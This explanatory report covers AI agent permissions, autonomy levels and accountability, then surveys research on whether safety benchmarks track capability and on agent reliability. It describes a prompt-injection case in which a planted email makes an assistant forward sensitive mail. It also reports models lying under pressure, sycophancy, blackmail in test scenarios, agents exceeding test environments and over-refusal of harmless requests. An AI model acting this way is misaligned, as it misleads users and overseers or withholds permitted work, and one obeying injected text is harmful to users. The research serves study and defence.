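# Whether AI Safety Can Be Inferred from Capability, and the Accountability Gap in AI Agents

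## What an AI agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and who answers for it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools to take actions, over many steps, towards a goal. The model alone takes in and produces text, but the software can let it search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or pay an invoice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Programmers adopted agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, around the start of 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the public interface to Anthropic's models, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few per cent.

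As AI agents take on work that involves money and other people's records, people disagree about whether more capable models are also safer, and about whether anyone can establish afterwards what an agent did and answer for it.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and cite two current definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process and tool use. To classify real products, Staufer and colleagues required, among other conditions, at least three tool calls without human help, write access to a computer and a free choice of tools. For safety, the exact definition matters less than the tools, because they allow a mistake in text to have effects in the world.

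### One assistant, taken apart

A small company might give its office manager an AI assistant with access to the company's email, shared files and a command line (a window where typed commands control the computer directly). The manager might ask it to find last month's unpaid invoices and write to the customers.

The model is the trained network supplied by a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it still only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold passes the manager's request to the model along with a list of the available tools. The model outputs a short structured text that specifies one tool and its settings, such as a mailbox search for the word "invoice" since the first of the month. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats,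 perhaps forty times, until the model produces a final answer.

A permission is an action, account or resource that a deployer has made available to an agent. The deployer is whoever builds and runs the product on top of the model. Permissions are set outside the model, in the mail server, the file system and the database, and deployers easily get them wrong. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, gives typical examples in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. One tool is meant only to read a database but logs in with an identity that can also change and delete records. Another is meant to open one user's documents but connects through a privileged account that can access every user's files.

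An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. The office assistant might send internal mail freely but must get approval before messaging a customer. Commercial products place these gates differently. Staufer and colleagues found command-line agents that ask before editing files or running commands, and browser agents that stop only for high-risk steps such as signing in and paying.

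### The same model, harmless or dangerous

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let anyone compare systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites as examples OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications, and TheAgentCompany, which has 175 tasks typical of work at a software firm. The main score is normally the share of tasks completed, which doesn't show how the agent failed at the rest. An agent that stops and reports a problem scores zero on the task, as does one that deletes the wrong folder.

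Execution power is what an agent can do in a given deployment. It depends on the agent's capability, its tools, its permissions and how much it can do without approval. If the office assistant can only read mail, the worst it can do is give the manager a wrong summary. The risk is small but not zero, because someone might act on that summary. With a command line and the administrator's password, the same assistant could wipe the backups, lock out the staff or send the payroll to a stranger, even though its benchmark score would be unchanged.

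A poorly performing model can do this kind of damage as well as a good one. Deleting a folder of contracts takes one command, and a model that misreads "clear out the old drafts" can issue it. OWASP lists "a poorly-performing model" among the common triggers of excessive agency, its term for a weakness that lets unexpected or manipulated output cause damaging actions. OWASP attributes this weakness to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, all of which a deployer chooses. Practitioners have grown more worried about excessive agency. It rose from sixth place to third when OWASP revised its ranking in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

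Even with the same permissions, a stronger model has more execution power than a weaker one, because it can complete sequences of steps that the weaker one would get wrong. A gain in capability may therefore reduce careless errors while increasing the harm the agent could do, and which effect is larger has to be measured.

Prompt injection, ranked first on the same list, is an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. It works because a language model receives instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm separation between them. OWASP gives an example similar to the office assistant. A company wants incoming mail summarised and installs a mail plugin that can also send messages. An attacker then sends an email telling the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward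 it. OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read mail, a login that grants read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. Any one of these would stop the theft without changing the model.

It is harder to say how common prompt injection is outside demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop the attack, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare. OWASP's advice makes sense in either case, which is to assume that the model will eventually follow a hostile instruction and to limit what can happen when it does.

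### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they can do without approval. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to act without the user's involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. To show how the grades differ, they keep the model, tools, computer, and request the same. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

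| Level | The user's role | Who does what | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps when called on | Suggests search terms, summarises reports that the user opens |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads papers while the user analyses data |
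| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Revises its plan on the user's comments, asks which literature to pursue |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles or consequential actions | Asks for a login, an access key or a yes to the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can watch the logs or switch it off | Delivers a finished report with code and figures |

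*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to grade agents inside companies, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work, and compares them with the levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues add the argument that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent can operate at level 1 because its developer requires it to ask before acting. A weak agent can operate at level 5 if its job is narrow enough, and their example is an agent that has only a calculator and does sums all day without supervision. That agent is highly autonomous but can affect almost nothing, so the level alone is a poor measure of execution power.

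An agent's assigned level can also overstate how involved the user is. If a level 4 agent needs one click to proceed and the user clicks without reading, the agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues raise this problem of rubber-stamping but don't resolve it.

Users also change how much an agent can do without approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval of every action, but users can turn that off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching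 at that moment. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so new models cannot be the whole explanation, and some of the added execution power came from users letting the agent do more without approval.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than their users grant them. Part of its case is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The tests had no real consequences, and Anthropic cautions that their results are not directly comparable with measurements of the autonomy users grant. Whether a model that succeeds half the time can handle a task depends largely on what happens when it fails.

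### Safety maturity

How far people should trust a model ought to depend on its safety maturity, the degree to which safe operation has been shown. Safety maturity has three levels. The first is behaviour, which covers whether the model keeps to its instructions and ignores an attacker's email. The second is safeguards, which are the product's permissions, gates, logs and off-switch. The third is how the organisation works, including who reviews incidents, who repeats the tests when the model changes, and who has the authority to shut the agent down. An office assistant that has never leaked a document may be mature at all three levels, or it may have been lucky or never handled anything sensitive.

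The word comes from software engineering. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out a framework of maturity levels at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) developed it in more detail. The five levels, from "initial" to "optimizing", graded how well an organisation defined, measured and controlled its software process, rather than the quality of the resulting product. Paulk and colleagues observed that organisations at the bottom level frequently produce working software through the exceptional efforts of good staff, but have no stable process from which to predict the next result.

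The same reasoning applies to a string of successful agent runs. Curtis also warned about grades, complaining in *A Mature View of the CMM* that many companies chased the next level for its own sake ("Level 5 by 1995!") and that assessments then drew canned answers. In June 2026, OWASP applied maturity grading to agents with a framework meant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), to close the gap between the agents organisations deploy and the governance those agents require. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, describes it as grading deployment and governance on separate axes, so a company can score high for the agents it builds and zero for how it governs them.

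### Who answers

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain an action to someone able to judge it, and face consequences. The accountability gap is the difference between what an agent can cause and what people can trace, explain, answer for and put right.

It is often hard to identify who should answer for an AI agent's action, because several parties contribute to it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer and the user. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. Each party could blame the others, since the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases,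 and the user could have withheld their credit card. Even the airline could have insisted on a human buyer. The paper argues that at least one human entity, a person or a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but it leaves open which one.

One claim about agents is that growing capability is evidence of safety maturity. This is plausible because a better model should misread fewer requests and catch more of its own mistakes. But whether the claim can be tested depends on how capability is defined. Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness" partly by how reliably a system achieves its goals, and they allow those goals to include safety targets, so a more agentic system is to some degree safer by definition. If capability means only best performance on tasks, evidence could refute the claim. Even then, a model's score is most directly evidence about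 its behaviour and can't show whether the office manager's mail login is read-only.

The accountability claim is that AI agents' power to act has grown faster than accountability for their actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion piece prompted by OpenAI and Anthropic agents that reached beyond their test environments, comes close to this claim. It describes the question as whether engineering, governance and operational controls are keeping pace with the models.

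Whether safety can be inferred from capability is a separate question from whether anyone can be held accountable for what an agent does. Even if each new model is safer than the last, a company could run thousands of agents under one shared account with no usable logs, so that nobody could trace a rare failure to a decision or a person. A hospital could maintain accountability for an erratic model, even if capability is no guide to safety, by allowing it only to read appointment records, logging every call, and naming the manager who must explain any error to the patients concerned.

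## Whether safety scores rise with capability

### The case that abler models are safer

One reason to expect more capable models to be safer is that many accidents, such as emailing the wrong customer, are errors of competence, which better models make less often. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) accept this point in *Safetywashing*. It is a reason to expect fewer accidental harms per task when the user means well. But a more capable model is also more useful to someone who means harm, and total harm may not fall, because a deployer who sees fewer errors may give the agent more tasks and permissions.

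More capable models also understand instructions and norms better. A weak model may not realise that a payroll file is confidential. Ren and colleagues record two stronger versions of this argument. One is that a developer can simply tell a model not to be racist once the model understands what racism is. The other is that more intelligent people tend to behave more prosocially, and that cooperation helps with almost any goal, so more capable machines should come to behave decently. Better understanding directly supports safety only in the sense of knowing what one ought to do. The usual reply is that a sociopath can know the moral rules and have no inclination to follow them.

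Another premise is that developers have to make powerful products safe in order to sell them, since nobody wants to buy an agent that leaks customer records. In 2024, Ren and colleagues could still cite self-driving cars, which companies had not deployed widely because the cars were not robust enough. This premise supports expecting safety from harms that buyers notice and care about. It is weaker for harms that fall on outsiders or are rare enough to surface long after the sale, and competition can also push a company to ship early. Unlike the other premises, it implies that more capable models are safer because companies put more work into making them safe, so a company that skipped that work would have a capable but unsafe model.

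The unqualified conclusion that more capable models are safer requires them to be safer in all of these senses, and in others that no premise supports, such as resistance to misuse. If the conclusion were true, scores would rise with capability on every kind of safety test.

### Turning the question into a number

To measure this, Ren and colleagues used the scores of 26 chat models (language models trained to converse and follow instructions) on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores were widely spread.

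To reduce each row to a single number they used principal component analysis. It finds the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible from model to model. This set of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's capability score is its weighted sum:

capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the chat models, this number captured 70.8% of the variance in all 12 benchmarks, because a model that is good at one tends to be good at the rest. The weights are higher for benchmarks that separate the models well, though a plain average would probably produce a similar ranking. The scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

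They then ran the models on dozens of safety benchmarks, recoded every result so that higher means safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between each safety score and the capability score. They call this the capabilities correlation. Spearman's measure looks only at order. It is +1 if the safety ranking matches the capability ranking exactly, −1 if it is the exact reverse, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties,

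ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

The example below shows the arithmetic, using real capability scores and two invented sets of safety results. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Invented quiz on norms (rank) | Invented share of jailbreaks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
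| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 (1) | 88% (1) | 55% (3) |
| Yi 34B Chat | 1.73 (2) | 80% (3) | 48% (4) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.72 (3) | 82% (2) | 35% (5) |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 (4) | 61% (4) | 90% (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 (5) | 40% (5) | 62% (2) |

On the quiz, two models swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test, the squared rank differences are 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, totaling 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5. Ren and colleagues would write these as 90% and −50%. If Llama-2 had resisted 30% of the jailbreaks instead of 90%, the jailbreak correlation would be 0, so with five models a single result can change the conclusion.

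For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, the two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

### What the 26 models showed

The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. They would all be high and positive if safety came with capability. The last column gives the correlation with computation used in training, which Ren and colleagues could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

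| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Correct judgements on everyday moral cases | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | True answers in place of popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different social groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
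| GCG | Resists jailbreaks built by an optimisation program | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

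About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Those near the top of the table mostly test what a model knows or can work out. ETHICS, for example, scores whether a model labels a situation correctly, which mostly takes reading and reasoning. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test score what a model does when it has a choice, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowing and acting only as a rough guide, and they recommend measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of guessing it from the benchmark's description.

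Their results on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, show why. Scores correlate with capability at 76.8% when the passage accompanying a question contains the answer, but at −37.3% when it doesn't and the unbiased response is to say so.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later study, measured accuracy and honesty on the same questions. The researchers gave models a prompt with a reason to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They also asked about the same fact neutrally, three times, to establish what the model would say without pressure. They counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted a consistent neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to give more accurate neutral answers (a correlation of 87.3%) but to be less honest (−59.9%).

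That negative figure may partly reflect how the test defines lying. A model with no consistent answer to the neutral question cannot lie by this definition, so ignorance raises its honesty score. Similarly, a model looks safe on WMDP if it gets the questions wrong. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate science. It may have refused the harmful tasks, or tried them and failed. Negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that more capable models have worse inclinations, but good evidence that some of the safety of weak models is incompetence, which the next upgrade will remove.

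### Why a high correlation makes a score weak evidence

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. Capability accounts for about 68% of the variation in ETHICS rankings and about 18% of the variation in TAP jailbreak rankings. Because capability already predicts most of a model's standing on ETHICS, whatever its developer did about safety, the ETHICS score adds little evidence about safety.

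A property that improves with scale can still matter a great deal. An office assistant that can't tell a confidential file from a public one is a liability, and it is good news that more capable models make this mistake less often. But Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers will do more good working on problems that stay the same or get worse with scale. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their short summary of the work, gives this as its main advice.

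Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. It doesn't require dishonesty. People tend to count work from a well-known safety team as safety work whatever it contains, and researchers frame ordinary capability projects as safety to win grants. Companies under public or regulatory pressure report whichever scores make them look responsible. BBQ includes questions whose answers are in the passage as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported its scores on them as a safety result.

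In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This is unsurprising, because a biased model and a model that reasons badly can pick the same wrong answer. Yet BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark they found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

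A subtler case is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster states and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. People often use it to judge calibration, meaning whether things a model gives a 70% chance come true 70% of the time. But for answers that are right or wrong it is the sum of two parts:

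Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

*c* is the stated confidence, and *a* is the share of answers given at that confidence that are correct. Only the left-hand part measures calibration. The other part shrinks as answers become reliably correct.

Suppose model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B assigns 99% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.098. B scores much better than A on a measure meant to reward calibration, even though it is worse calibrated.

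Real models showed the same pattern. Across the chat models in the 2024 study, Brier scores on a broad exam-style benchmark had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, compared with 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the left-hand part. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then stays about the same. Ren and colleagues nevertheless recommend using calibration error everywhere, because researchers have ignored such restrictions before. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which has models forecast events in simulated worlds, also reports an absolute correlation of 0.634 between Brier scores and a general capability index across 31 models, at its first forecast horizon.

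### What these correlations can't settle

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since scores assigned by coin toss would also correlate at about zero. The correlation also depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score correlates at +0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe, computed from the same answers, correlates at only +0.16. The headline score also has a worse flaw, which is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690 and beat five of the 21 real models.

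A harder problem is that newer models are usually both more capable and better trained for safety. A positive correlation across models may therefore reflect the safety training and not show what capability does alone. The 2024 data allow a rough check on how much training matters, because Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but mostly had no training to refuse. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation between capability and resistance was −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. On plain harmful requests, it was −65.5% and −18.2%. Training after the base stage evidently weakened the link between being able to do harm and doing it.

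Further training could reverse such a link. Desai and colleagues put 1,000 WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused 666 of them, and they scored refusals as wrong answers, so a very capable model appeared to have little knowledge of weapons. If enough developers trained their strongest models this way, the −87.5% in the table would move towards zero or turn positive, even though the models might still have the knowledge.

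The sample also has only 26 models, all of them open and released by early 2024. They came from eight developers, and eight of the models belong to one family (Qwen-1.5), so they are not independent. Even if they were, an observed correlation of −31% would be compatible with true values from about −63% to +8%, by a standard approximation. The correlations for ETHICS and WMDP are too large for chance to explain, but those for jailbreaks are much less certain.

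### Models of 2025 and 2026

The closest replication is by Desai and colleagues, who ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after checks. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with capability than with other safety scores, though the average difference in strength was small (0.04). Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour, a group that includes WMDP and sycophancy, had a strong negative correlation with capability. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so the broad 2024 result was not limited to older models. The sample leans towards open models, and its closed models include small versions such as GPT-5 nano.

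The relationship between capability and conduct looks different from how it looked in 2024. Wang and colleagues ranked models from 2024 and 2025 by two knowledge tests and compared the rankings with the models' behaviour. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they widened the panel to about 40 models, the last two figures became −0.16 and +0.34. The jailbreak correlations in the 2024 study were all negative. The change only hints that developers have got better at protecting their strongest models, because the attacks and models differ and the uncertainty is wide. These correlations do not show how the models fare against determined human attackers.

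Their work also shows how easily results from a small panel of models can mislead. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Other recent studies find weak or mixed links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to take dangerous actions in agent-like settings, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of that ranking, was among the models most prone to dangerous actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly ranked, was among the least prone. *HarmProfile* (2026) reports that more capable models can produce a wider range of harmful content (r = 0.55). The severity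 of the content also rose with capability, but the correlation was weak enough (r = 0.35) that it could be due to chance.

Comparing models from the same developer partly separates the effect of capability from that of safety training, and the link between capability and safety nearly disappears in these comparisons. Within single developers, Wang and colleagues found both positive and negative correlations, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Models from different developers with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations, using a harm score on which higher is safer. Claude Opus 4.8 is 0.71 points more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scores 0.09 lower on harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.61 points more capable than Gemini 3 Flash but scores only 0.11 higher. *ForesightSafety-SAGE*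 (2026), which runs agents through multi-turn scenarios, reports that newer versions are safer in some model families, by varying amounts.

This pattern fits the market premise better than the idea that good conduct comes with intelligence. Models seem to be safe in the ways their developers train for, and these differ between developers. So a buyer who knows only that a model is more capable than its predecessor knows very little about how it will behave under pressure or temptation.

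The premise about errors of competence has better support. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) describes an experiment that planted decoy tools among an agent's options to see which it would wrongly choose. Two small open models chose one kind of decoy, the "parameter trap", 25% and 29% of the time, while six larger commercial models chose it less than 1% of the time on average. The large models chose another kind, the "capability mirage", in about 22% of cases, roughly as often as the small ones did. Among the commercial models, the developer again seemed to matter more than the tier. Anthropic's two models did best, and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight models are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that some errors, though not all, become rarer as capability increases.

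Safety may also not be a single quantity that can rise with capability. *DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on severe risks, and none leads on more than two dimensions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common factors in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models and fitted the data badly, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones that looked harmful, and scores on the relevant tests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A company that picks its office assistant by the best score for refusing harmful requests may find that it also refuses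 to write a firm letter to a customer who hasn't paid.

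## Whether more capable agents are more reliable

People who rely on an agent have to plan around its failures. Two office assistants might each process 80% of invoices correctly. If one always gets domestic invoices right and foreign ones wrong, the manager can work this out in a week and do the foreign ones by hand. If the other's errors are random, the manager has to check every invoice.

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. More capable agents succeed more often, so one might expect them to be more reliable too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in detail in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

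The researchers took their categories from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and railways. Consistency is whether a system does the same thing under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change, and predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. They use "safety" narrowly to mean how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm that does. They studied only ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

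Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't estimate this probability for agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent will meet. Their scores run from 0 to 1, but an overall score of 0.87 is not a probability.

### How the tests worked

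The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and in its airline tasks the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier checks had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Besides distorting accuracy scores, a wrong key makes an agent look overconfident when it has solved the task and is confident about it.

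Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the randomness in how a model picks words, so that any differences between runs came from hardware and server load. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reword each task in five ways, with abbreviations and typos that imitate how people type. In other runs they made tools time out or return errors, or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the records and judged whether the agent had broken a constraint, such as the rule against changing a booking without the customer's consent.

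### Doing the same thing twice

Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeded. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which an agent solves task *t*, and there are *T* tasks,

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time has the same accuracy, but its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If each task is run five times, the first agent solves 80% of tasks on every run, while the second has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of doing so on any given task.

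With only five runs, chance agreement between runs pushes the score up, and the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average. Scores in an early version of the study were too low because its formula gave zero to any task on which the runs didn't all agree. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the formula above corrects it.

The overall consistency score also includes the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

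### Changed conditions and stated confidence

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. According to Princeton University's public *GPT-5.2* page, the model solved 60.3% of τ-bench tasks under normal conditions and scored 0.87 for robustness to reworded requests. This means that rewording cut its accuracy to about 53%.

To measure calibration, the researchers sort tasks into groups by stated confidence and compute

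P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group *b*, *N* is the total, ȳ_b is the share of the group that the agent got right and c̄_b is its mean stated confidence. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task and gets 70% right scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

An assistant that claims 70% confidence on every invoice may be well calibrated, but its ratings don't help the manager decide which ones to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate the invoices it handled correctly from those it got wrong. It is the chance that a task the agent solved has a higher rating than one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the overall reliability score, Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination but also partly depends on accuracy.

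### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a constraint with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (mean severity of those violations)

Violations of low, medium and high severity score 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a task with several violations gets the score of the worst one. If an agent breaks a constraint in 2% of tasks, with a mean severity of 0.5, its safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. Even with this nearly perfect score, the agent would break constraints in 20 of 1,000 tasks. Those violations could all be of medium severity, or about seven could be high and the rest low.

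Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because the worst harm comes from rare events, which an average would hide. If safety made up a quarter of the total, those 20 violations would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a slight gain in consistency would cancel that out. They treat safety as a separate condition that an agent's other strengths can't offset. But the safety score is also an average, and under its weights one wiped database counts the same as four minor slips.

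### What the 15 models showed

Accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrower set of possible actions makes steady behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. Consistency can differ between the two benchmarks even for a single model. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

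The table shows six of the 15 agents on the team's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, ordered from least to most accurate. Each figure is the average of the two benchmarks.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness | Tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 67% |
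| 27.9% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 86% |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 94% |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 98% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 99% |

Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Part of the explanation may also be that weak agents fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent. This would help explain why the agent with 16.7% accuracy has a consistency of 0.80. But the four most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the four most consistent, at 0.81 to 0.87, so the paper's summary that consistency has hardly improved seems a little too negative for them.

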